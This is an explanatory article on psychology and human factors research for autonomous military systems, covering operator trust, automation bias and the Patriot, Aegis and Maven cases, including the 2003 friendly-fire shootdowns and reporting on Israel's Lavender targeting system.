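# Human psychology and human factors research for autonomous military machines

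## What are autonomous military machines, and how do people work with them?

Autonomous military machines are weapons, vehicles and computer programs that carry out part of a military task, such as finding a target or driving a supply route, without a person directing every step. People still switch them on, set their limits, monitor them, fight beside them and answer for the results. Psychology and human factors research studies what operators notice and miss, when they trust the machine, and how the work affects them. Many of the field's ideas come from older studies of autopilots and industrial control rooms. Armed forces now have a practical need for this research because some of these machines are already being used in wars.

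### Automated and autonomous

An autonomous system chooses among courses of action to reach a goal, including in situations its designers did not script, whereas an automated system follows a fixed program. Ilachinski (2017) made this distinction in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. He also warned that no definition of autonomy was generally accepted, and he wrote of autonomous systems in this strict sense as something that did not yet exist.

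Weapons policy uses the word differently. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The human factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen explains that "select" here means picking out targets of a general class, whereas an ordinary guided missile homes in on a particular target that a person has already chosen (Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*). Schraagen also notes that such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and that it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. NATO's definition of autonomy seems to set a higher bar, because it requires a system to pursue desired goals using "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness", though within limits set by its programming.

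A simple machine can be allowed to do a lot without a person, and a complex one can be allowed to do little. For the people involved, the more useful distinction is often between a weapon that selects and engages targets and a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. A gun designed in the 1970s can select and engage targets, while very sophisticated software may only support a person's decision.

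### Four machines

Phalanx is a gun that defends warships at close range against incoming missiles and aircraft. The crew sets limits for targets, such as speed and angle of approach, and then activates the system. Schraagen explains that it then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits, including friendly aircraft. Phalanx is automated by Ilachinski's definition but autonomous by the Pentagon's. The land-based Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, also has an automatic mode.

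Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters are much newer. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) describes the "loyal wingman" idea, in which a pilot assigns tasks to a few cheaper aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The US Air Force ordered two models into production in June 2026, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. In the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, officials call the aircraft "semi-autonomous" and say they plan to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade.

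Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters are not yet an established part of the US Air Force. The service took delivery of an FQ-42 in September (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). The type was already flying with crewed fighters that month, but realistic teaming trials still lay ahead (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In early December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported a test launch of an air-to-air missile. The software is further behind than the airframe. Three companies are competing to supply it, and the Air Force expects to pick a main supplier by summer 2027 (The Aviationist, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The design also lets the service move any approved supplier's software from one aircraft type to another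 and update it quickly. This complicates psychological research, because pilots have to learn to predict the software, and a finding about one version may not hold for the next, even though the aircraft looks the same.

Ground robots are heavily used, mostly for dull and dangerous carrying. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives 25,143 supply and evacuation missions for August 2026, up from 7,511 in January. In one Ukrainian brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are of this kind and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Combat missions get most of the news coverage. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted targeting on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. A year earlier, a single armed robot, the Droid TW 12.7, defended a road junction for 45 days while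 a drone overhead sent target data to the robot's operator (Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026)).

"Robot" is a slightly misleading word for most of these vehicles. A person drives them remotely, by radio or fibre-optic cable, and any autonomy they have tends to cover specific tasks, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out. Ukraine's experience therefore provides more evidence about remote control than about autonomy.

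The fourth machine, Maven Smart System, is the US military's main targeting software, built by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of what a user sees. The software puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map; at the US command for the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target. When the user selects it, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, showing the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models also let analysts search the data by asking questions in ordinary English. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon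 official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Armed forces call all these pairings human-machine teams, meaning people and machines that depend on each other to do a shared task. Some writers use the term only for people working with robots. The Atlantic Council argues that it should also cover software like Maven, because most contact between military personnel and AI is with programs that have no physical form.

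### Who decides, and in how much time

People usually sort these systems into three groups by how they are controlled. With a person "in the loop", the machine waits for approval before each action, as Maven does before a strike. With a person "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it, as Phalanx does in automatic mode. With the person "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after launch. The usual example is a loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area from the air until it detects a target such as an enemy radar, then dives into it.

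If the person does nothing, the strike happens with Phalanx but not with Maven.

The label "on the loop" means that a person can stop the machine, but not that they would have time to do so. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers two kilometres in six seconds. In that time, the supervisor of a ship's gun would have to notice that it was about to fire, work out that the target was friendly, and reach the switch on the console. An experiment would be needed to find out whether a tired sailor could do this in time.

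Approval can become just as cursory when people have many targets to approve. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams worked at once and may have prepared some targets well beforehand. Staffing figures give a better idea of the effort per target. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. If the output was the same, each target received about a hundredth of the human labour. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, which may be true, but its evidence is about speed and headcount. Testing judgement would require counting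 how many wrong yellow boxes the users caught.

Remote control has a different weakness. The operator decides everything, but only while the link holds, and jamming, weather or terrain can break it. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Ukrainian robot travelled for 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier, who survived. On the way, an enemy drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, Bidochko writes. During that time nobody controlled it, whoever was officially in charge.

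Schraagen argues, on the other hand, that much of the deciding happens before any target appears. Whoever sets Phalanx's speed limits, or the area a Harpy will search, has already ruled most possible actions in or out. He therefore prefers the term "bounded autonomy", and he thinks these bounds make human control over such weapons possible. This is a fair objection to anyone who looks only at the final decision to fire. But limits set in advance protect people only as far as the person setting them foresaw the situation, and an enemy has good reason to create situations that nobody foresaw.

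### The people concerned

Operators are the most obvious group. They include the sailor at the console, the analyst using Maven, and the soldier steering a robot from a dugout. Commanders decide where to use the machine and under what limits, and they answer for the outcome, often without seeing the operator's screen. People in the two roles can work far apart. Schraagen notes that in American drone operations over Afghanistan, attention went mostly to the crews who flew the aircraft, although the "customer" elsewhere designated the targets.

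Other soldiers work next to a machine that someone else controls. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him. The seventh, which he had not chosen and could not steer, brought him out after a 64-kilometre journey.

Enemy soldiers and civilians encounter the machine with no training on it and no display. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near the town of Lyman, probably the first recorded case of its kind, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Anyone surrendering to a robot has to guess whether a person is watching through the camera, and whether that person will understand the gesture and honour it. A civilian who meets an armed robot in the street has to make the same guess.

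### The fields and their vocabulary

Psychology studies how people perceive, judge, feel and behave. Human factors studies how people perceive, decide and act with equipment, and applies that knowledge to design. Human-systems integration is a management process that brings human factors, staffing, training and safety into the development of a system. Suppose sailors stop checking a gun's targets after it has chosen a few hundred correctly. A psychologist would study why their attention fades. A human factors engineer would test a different display. The human-systems integration staff would have to get the new display, an extra crew member or more hours of training into the programme while there was still money and time to change it.

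Six terms recur in this research. Trust is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. A soldier in the lead truck of a convoy trusts the driverless trucks behind her if she believes they will stop when she does. The US Army hopes to use such convoys, and *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate that they would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk. The paper also discusses Ilachinski's remark that trust is not an innate trait of a system. Trust is the soldier's attitude toward the truck, which is distinct from the reliability that engineers can build into it.

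Reliance is what a person does with a machine's output, such as following it, checking it or ignoring it. Reliance does not always match trust. For example, a soldier may think driverless trucks are dangerous but still lead a convoy of them because those are her orders.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well it performs in a given situation. A crew is well calibrated if it leaves the ship's gun in automatic mode during a missile attack on the open sea and turns that mode off when its own helicopters are returning. Konaev and colleagues point out that too little trust wastes time and leaves capable equipment unused, while too much leads people to rely on equipment that is limited or untested.

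Two of the terms name errors. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an analyst might approve a strike on a farm lorry that the machine has boxed as a launcher, or overlook the real launcher because it has no box. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results, as when a commander who has seen one bad recommendation goes back to choosing aircraft by instinct and chooses worse. Neither error can be identified just from how often someone relies on the machine. An observer who sees an analyst accept 99 out of 100 recommendations cannot call it bias without knowing how many were right, which in war can take months to establish and may never be known.

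Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A robot's driver has it when he sees a treeline, recognises it as a likely hiding place for a drone crew and expects an attack at the next bend. If the vehicle has been driving itself for an hour and suddenly returns control to him, he has to rebuild that awareness from a camera picture before his authority over the machine is useful.

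## Why is present understanding judged insufficient for military use?

Airline pilots have had trouble when automation suddenly hands back control since it spread through their cockpits in the 1980s, and drivers of self-driving vehicles have the same problem. In 2001, the US Army was planning Future Combat Systems, a force in which soldiers would direct semi-autonomous vehicles and weapons. Barnett and Holmquist warned in *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers* that these soldiers might face the same difficulties as pilots, and some new ones. Since then, official advisers and academics have repeatedly judged that armed forces know too little about how people work with such machines, or make too little use of what they know. Several of these critics make both complaints, which need different remedies.

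### The warnings, 2001 to 2017

Barnett, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, and Holmquist, of the University of Central Florida, took their evidence from aviation. In 1985, a Boeing 747 at 41,000 feet was losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not see how serious the loss was. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. Barnett and Holmquist suggested that such cases are a distinct class of error, caused by the way people and automation interact.

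Barnett and Holmquist foresaw that soldiers would need sustained attention to monitor a machine for faults, but would also have to divide their attention to direct several robots. They called this combination impossible, given human limits. They wanted the Army to study soldiers with simulated robots before it built real ones. Their questions included whether the flow of information would overload a soldier and how the machines would change the job of leading a unit.

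The US military learned mostly by using the machines. It had 163 uncrewed aircraft in 2003 and nearly 11,000 ten years later, by Ilachinski's figures. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the services had rushed equipment to war without enough training or support, and that troops often first learned to use it in combat. In the rush, the equipment also bypassed formal testing. Commanders and operators did not trust it to work as intended in every situation, and the task force counted this among the main obstacles to wider use.

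The task force also told the Pentagon to stop using "levels of autonomy", the scales that rank a machine from full human control to full independence. Its main objection was that the scales focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The scales also assume that a machine is at one level at a time, although a drone can be at two if it holds its course by itself while a person searches its video for targets. This affects research too, because readers of a result reported for "level six" can't tell what the person was doing.

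Four years later, trust was the central theme of the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). The study contrasted warehouses, where most commercial systems do safe and repetitive work, with battlefields, where an enemy tries to deceive or destroy them. It also explained why a machine makes an awkward teammate. The machine may have different sensors from the people around it and so perceive the situation differently. It may also reason in ways no person would, and it may not detect when it is outside the conditions its designers planned for. The Board warned that too much or too little trust would lead people to misapply these systems.

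Ilachinski, writing for CNA in 2017, thought the Board had offered only a "tepid" definition of trust and little guidance on using it. He found no agreed framework for autonomy that would connect theory, design, testing and operations, and no agreed account of how trust shapes an operator's dealings with a machine. Without these, a designer, a tester and a commander can all use the word "trust" and mean three different things. Among his recommendations was a programme of study on basic human-machine collaboration, for which he posed these questions:

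- What information does a person need to control several autonomous vehicles, and how much work can that person handle?
- How can people keep up as autonomous systems speed up operations?
- Which command relationships suit people and machines that work together?
- What is the best way to combine human decisions with the machine's?
- Which ways of handling data help people and machines share an understanding of the situation?

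These are very broad, and they are not new. Barnett and Holmquist had asked about workload and lines of authority sixteen years earlier.

The way a person's and a machine's decisions are combined can determine whether the pair does better or worse than either alone. Zacharias, in *Autonomous Horizons*, a set of slides from his time as the US Air Force's chief scientist, gives the example of a person who is right 90 percent of the time and a machine that is right 85 percent of the time. If the pair fails only when both are wrong, it succeeds in 1 − (0.10 × 0.15) of cases, or about 98 percent. If it succeeds only when both are right, it does so in 0.90 × 0.85 of cases, or about 77 percent. The arithmetic assumes that the two make their errors independently, which is a question for psychologists because a person who sees the machine's answer first may simply adopt it. The higher figure also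 assumes that when the person and machine disagree, somebody can tell which is right.

### Counting the word "trust"

The best-known attempt to measure the gap is *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, published in 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It examined basic, applied and advanced research in the public fiscal 2020 budget documents of the US Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but excluded the later stages of development. Of 789 research components related to autonomy, 18 (2.3 percent) mentioned the word "trust", as did 11 of the 287 related to AI (3.8 percent). Few of the research initiatives referred to both trust and human-machine collaboration.

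Konaev and colleagues concede in a footnote that their count left out related words, such as "reliability", "transparency", "predictability" and "explainability", which many project descriptions used. They argue that these words are not synonyms for trust, and they are right, since an engineer can make a truck more reliable without consulting soldiers.

The method has other problems. Budget documents describe projects briefly, for people who approve money, so the word "trust" may be missing from the description of a project that studies it, or appear in the description of one that doesn't. The count also gives small and large projects the same weight. Nobody has worked out how many of the 789 components should involve research on people, and some, such as a project on underwater navigation, may not need any. A search for "workload" or "situation awareness" would have given a better idea of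 how much psychology the Pentagon was paying for. The count is decent evidence that programme managers seldom described their work in terms of trust, but weak evidence about how much research was going on.

The fiscal 2020 figures are also old. By mid-2025, the Air Force was requesting $789 million (coincidentally the same as CSET's figure) for its uncrewed wingmen alone, according to Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025). The same Pentagon request included drone swarms and undersea drones. Applying the fiscal 2020 proportions to this spending would be guesswork.

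Konaev and colleagues followed the count with seven directions for research, which are more useful than the percentages. They put studies under operational conditions first. They also want joint research with allies, because a coalition could have trouble if one country's commanders rely on a system that another's refuse to use. Two of their proposals concern explanation. One is to compare the value of knowing how a system reached a conclusion with the value of inspecting its data and models. The other is to find out whether explanations still matter once a system is reliable.

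The remaining three are about workload, uncertainty and minimum standards. In a convoy that mixes crewed and driverless trucks, fewer soldiers share the work of watching and deciding, so each has more to do, and there is evidence that busy people make more automation bias errors. Researchers would need to find out how the heavier workload changes soldiers' trust in the system. They would also need to establish which kinds of uncertainty a system should report to its user, and how. Finally, Konaev and colleagues ask how reliable a system must be before soldiers can sensibly trust it, and how that threshold varies with the mission and the operator.

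### Do the existing findings carry over to war?

Critics give four main reasons for doubting that present knowledge is good enough. They are not equally strong.

Much of the research concerns autopilots and rule-based software that perform scripted tasks. Konaev and colleagues note that today's machine learning systems work differently, and they admit that the effect on trust is hard to predict. People might defer even more to a very sophisticated machine, or they might refuse to rely on something they cannot understand. This difference matters little for much of the equipment in service. Phalanx operates within limits that its crew sets in advance, so it is roughly the same kind of machine as the autopilots in earlier studies, and human attention has not changed since the 1980s. The difference matters much more for image recognition of the kind that Maven uses, because analysts have no list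 of the pictures a model will misclassify, whereas pilots can learn the conditions in which an autopilot disconnects.

Reliance on laboratory studies is a more serious limitation. According to Konaev and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied trust between people and machines under closely controlled conditions. In a 1991 aviation study cited by Barnett and Holmquist, pilots returned to manual flying with little difficulty in routine operations but made numerous errors in abnormal ones. If soldiers are similar, experiments in calm conditions will identify the right kinds of error but underestimate how often they happen. Experimenters cannot ethically reproduce the fear of death, and very few experiments include an opponent who has studied the machine in order to fool it. Both conditions now exist in Ukraine, but its robots are mostly under remote control, and no one there can keep the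 enemy's behavior constant while comparing two displays.

Many of the people studied were not in the armed forces. Airline pilots supplied much of the older evidence, and the Defense Science Board's 2012 task force noted that research on human-robot interaction was mainly about robots that assist or entertain people. In Britain, King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) similarly called the evidence on trust within the armed forces "significantly under-researched". Surveys of the public are a poor substitute. Konaev and colleagues cite one of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 25 percent of Americans, but they also cite earlier research on attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive group.

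How much the use of civilian participants matters depends on the finding. A sailor's eyes tire in the same way as a civilian's, and a professional pilot responsible for other people's lives is a reasonable stand-in for a soldier. But soldiers act under orders and alongside people who outrank them. CSET argues that individual units also have their own attitudes to technology, reinforced by training, and that these affect whether a soldier accepts an algorithm's conclusion, follows intuition or asks a superior. A civilian sample cannot show the effects of orders, rank or unit attitudes. Recruiting soldiers doesn't settle the matter either, since an Army Research Laboratory study of automated driving sorted participants into four groups by background, personality and attitudes, and found that the groups responded differently to the same automation.

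The last reason is that defence researchers tend to work on properties of the machine that should encourage trust, because trust itself is hard to define and harder to measure. DARPA, for example, has funded programmes to make AI robust against deception and to provide assurance for systems that learn. In the convoy example, a soldier needs to know what a driverless truck will do when it meets an obstacle, so the designer adds a function that answers "what if" questions.

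This is a sensible way to start, and the critics' own evidence partly supports it. Konaev and colleagues cite two experiments suggesting that reliability affects trust more than explanations do. But nobody can tell from the truck alone whether the soldier will use the new function under fire, or will stop checking its answers after a month of correct ones. There is also a risk that developers will try to increase trust rather than calibrate it. According to CSET, when an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight at a DARPA contest, the programme's manager said the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI". More trust is an improvement only for pilots who have too little of it, so good calibration will sometimes require a designer to make people more suspicious.

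### Weapons that keep learning

In *Trust but Verify*, the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) raise a difficulty that better engineering might make worse. They distinguish two kinds of trust. The first rests only on a judgement that something is predictable or reliable, and people can have it in any manufactured object. A soldier trusts a rifle in this way after firing it often enough. The second is closer to the trust between comrades, and depends on knowing what someone values and is trying to achieve.

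Roff and Danks are concerned with weapons that can respond to changes in context and make their own plans. In the slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they expected such weapons in the near future. The ability to adapt is the reason for buying such a weapon, but it also means the weapon will not always do what it did last time, so its record is a poorer guide than a rifle's. The soldier then has to rely on the second kind of trust, which depends on understanding what the weapon is trying to do. People build that understanding of each other slowly, through repeated dealings. If the weapon is also learning, it may change faster than the soldier's understanding of it, and Roff and Danks call the battlefield "a dangerous place to be figuring out the preferences and values" of such a machine.

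This argument is philosophical, not based on experiments, and it can be answered in several ways. Human comrades also learn and change, yet soldiers trust them. The Defense Science Board's 2016 study suggested giving a machine's teammates its training history, much as soldiers use a person's rank and service record to judge what to expect, and having people and machines rehearse missions together. A commander may also care more about whether a machine completes its task than about how it moves. For example, a driverless truck that learns new ways around craters becomes more reliable for deliveries, even though its movements become harder to predict.

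The most practical reply is to stop the weapon from learning while it is deployed, an option the Board mentioned, so that it carries out only the behaviour it has already learned. This would prevent the worst case, a weapon that changes halfway through a mission, but Roff and Danks distinguish between learning and planning, and a weapon with frozen software can still make a plan that surprises its crew. The software will also change between missions whenever the manufacturer updates it. Ilachinski concluded that a single approval before entering service is not enough for a system that learns from experience, and that it needs retesting and recertification at intervals that depend on what it has been through. Similarly, the crew's trust in the weapon may be out of date after each update.

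### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Barnett and Holmquist ended their paper by stressing how much was already known. They thought the Army could use existing findings to model how soldiers would interact with its future vehicles, then check the models by testing users before the equipment reached the field. The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force described a "solid base of knowledge that is widely underutilized" in uncrewed systems, and expected that established design principles would reduce staffing, workload and errors if programmes applied them.

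The history of one finding supports this view. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation helps least when the workload is highest. Barnett and Holmquist made the same point in 2001 about flight computers, which help most during cruise, when pilots have little to do, and create extra work near the airport, when pilots have to reprogram them for each change of route. Zacharias was still presenting it to the Air Force as a lesson about automation in 2016. Since the same warning was still being given after 33 years, a shortage of research is probably not the main problem.

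Those who call for more research may also have an interest in it. Ilachinski's first recommendation was that institutions specialising in operational analysis, as CNA does, should act as go-betweens for the military and commercial developers. This does not make him wrong, but neither his list of open questions nor the 57 research objectives that the US National Academies later set out can show how much of the trouble in service comes from unanswered questions.

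The 2012 task force, however, considered existing knowledge incomplete. It found that studies of human-robot interaction had mostly described what happens and had offered much less guidance on what to build. It wanted models from which engineers could derive design criteria and test standards, an account of what operators must know about a system to keep trusting it, and affordable ways to collect data on how troops use these machines in the field. It also thought research on uncrewed systems would need its own funding.

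So the two views are compatible, because they are mostly about different kinds of knowledge. Someone designing a console for a ship's gun can learn from decades of research that the sailor's attention will fade, but only an experiment can show how many seconds of warning that sailor will need in the fourth hour of a night watch, with friendly helicopters nearby and a missile on the way. Further experiments will not help a designer who ignores the general finding. Accidents provide a rough way to tell which kind of knowledge was lacking. If investigators find an error that psychologists had described before the weapon entered service, the failure was in applying existing knowledge.

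## What have failures in war shown about people and automated weapons?

The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and psychologists had described the errors behind both losses years earlier. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In 1992 he summarised the research on people and automation for the air defence branch and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious with its automatic mode. Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that his advice had no effect. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is describing his own foresight, but the official findings fit his account fairly well.

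A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and picks out threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and it can mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

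In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came in too fast for Patriot operators to control each step of an interception. Problems appeared within days. Signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars produced false targets, and Patriot units later switched to manual firing, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Hawley thinks the Army was still complacent after the war. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) points out that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

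### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator. The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the crew had about a minute to decide and obeyed the rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

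Commanders then wanted a second look before anything launched. Hawley explains that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's findings, and Hawley supplies the details of the order and the firing mode:

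1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the air defence command centre marked the track as a missile. No such missile existed.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported the missile and concluded that it was heading for them.
3. The tactical director at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare.
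4. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
5. Near the expected point of interception, the Patriot missile switched to its own seeker, which found one of the jets. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command said that operators mistook the jet for a missile, whereas Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a fault that would fit both accounts. When Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. Central Command found that the second battery's report had made operators "increasingly confident". But if the radars were interfering with each other, both batteries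 were reporting the same error, so the second report should not have made anyone more confident.

### Where the causes lay

Poor training is the cause with the strongest evidence. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", and the British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise general types of threat, with little practice on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. But the Ministry of Defence described them as fully trained, which suggests that the fault lay more in what the Army taught than in this crew.

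Unit culture is hard to separate from training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Reacting quickly makes sense against a ballistic missile, but someone who fires within seconds has no time to discover that the computer is wrong. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the mistaken engagement. Requiring a person's approval did not prevent these errors. Hawley's rule of thumb is that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

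There is less evidence about the role of rank. The tactical director gave his order at battalion level, while the launchers were in the batteries below him, so someone else sat at the firing controls. None of these accounts describes a junior soldier who doubted the track and kept quiet, so deference to a superior, a familiar problem in airline cockpits, is only a possibility here. In Hawley's view, personnel policy did matter. The Army reduced its crews' experience after 1991, and its routine postings still moved soldiers out of the control station before they became proficient.

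Hawley's main complaint about the interface is that automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The standby arrangement was an improvised way to add one, but it meant that "ready", which normally means "prepare", had the effect of "fire". CSET reports that a 2005 Defense Science Board review also found the displays, software and operating rules poorly suited to the mission.

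The threat was partly real, since Iraq was firing ballistic missiles. The battery that shot down the Tornado had intercepted one the day before, according to FlightGlobal. But the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the British board thought they should have matched what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and the crew had little control over most of them.

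Ding argues that explanations centred on the crew miss earlier causes. Patriot had already had trouble identifying friendly aircraft in exercises, and pilots feared flying near its batteries. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had postponed most testing with soldiers until the design was nearly finished. In a briefing after the war, the Army admitted that Patriot's poor identification record was known, and it recommended manual operation, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Ding makes a good case that better crews could not have solved the identification problem in a minute. He is less persuasive on the F/A-18, where a crew that understood its firing mode could have avoided the launch.

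Hawley writes that the Army responded by adding oversight of firing decisions, putting similar incidents into its training and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and in 2017 he reported that crews still made the same kinds of errors in tests when events departed from the script.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on many US Navy ships. Both can detect, identify and fire at a target without a person's approval, and both let an operator halt the engagement. The Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode and trust the result. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and warned in a 1991 training manual that the identification equipment might be faulty. CSET concludes that an organisation's staffing, doctrine and training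 can bias its people towards trusting the machine or their own judgement.

The comparison is useful, but it does not separate the effect of organisation from the effect of equipment as cleanly as CSET implies. CSET's own table of functions shows that an Aegis crew can switch on automatic identification for a particular area without switching on automatic firing, and can combine several such settings. Hawley describes a much cruder choice on Patriot. Sailors may therefore have been more involved partly because their equipment gave them more to do.

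Scepticism about a machine does not guarantee restraint either. The Navy manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not return the correct signal. A crew that followed this advice would also have endangered a Tornado with broken identification equipment.

The Navy's worst Aegis accident happened in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it as a descending fighter. CSET treats this as a case of people failing to use accurate information. Ding adds that the display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator during development.

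Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number. If so, sailors who asked for an update would have received the altitude of an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away, and relied on correct data about the wrong aircraft. The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of people distrusting a machine. The manual that CSET quotes dates from three years after the incident, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

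In a more recent accident, sailors in the service that favoured human judgement also trusted their equipment too much. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit, and the crew ejected. The network that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours that evening, and the jets appeared on the ship's system as "unknown". According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that this network and the identification equipment were working.

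### Software that proposes targets

Official inquiries provide most of the evidence on Patriot and Aegis. For decision-support software, the public has to rely on journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous.

The best-known report on such software is *Lavender* (2024), which Yuval Abraham wrote for the magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. Officers said they might spend 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 names were wrong, and checking the person's sex would have caught very few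 of them.

The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army and the officers contradict each other on what the software did. They may disagree less about how targets were checked, since the officers were describing what they usually did and not what the army's rules required. Logs showing how long analysts spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, could settle much of the dispute.

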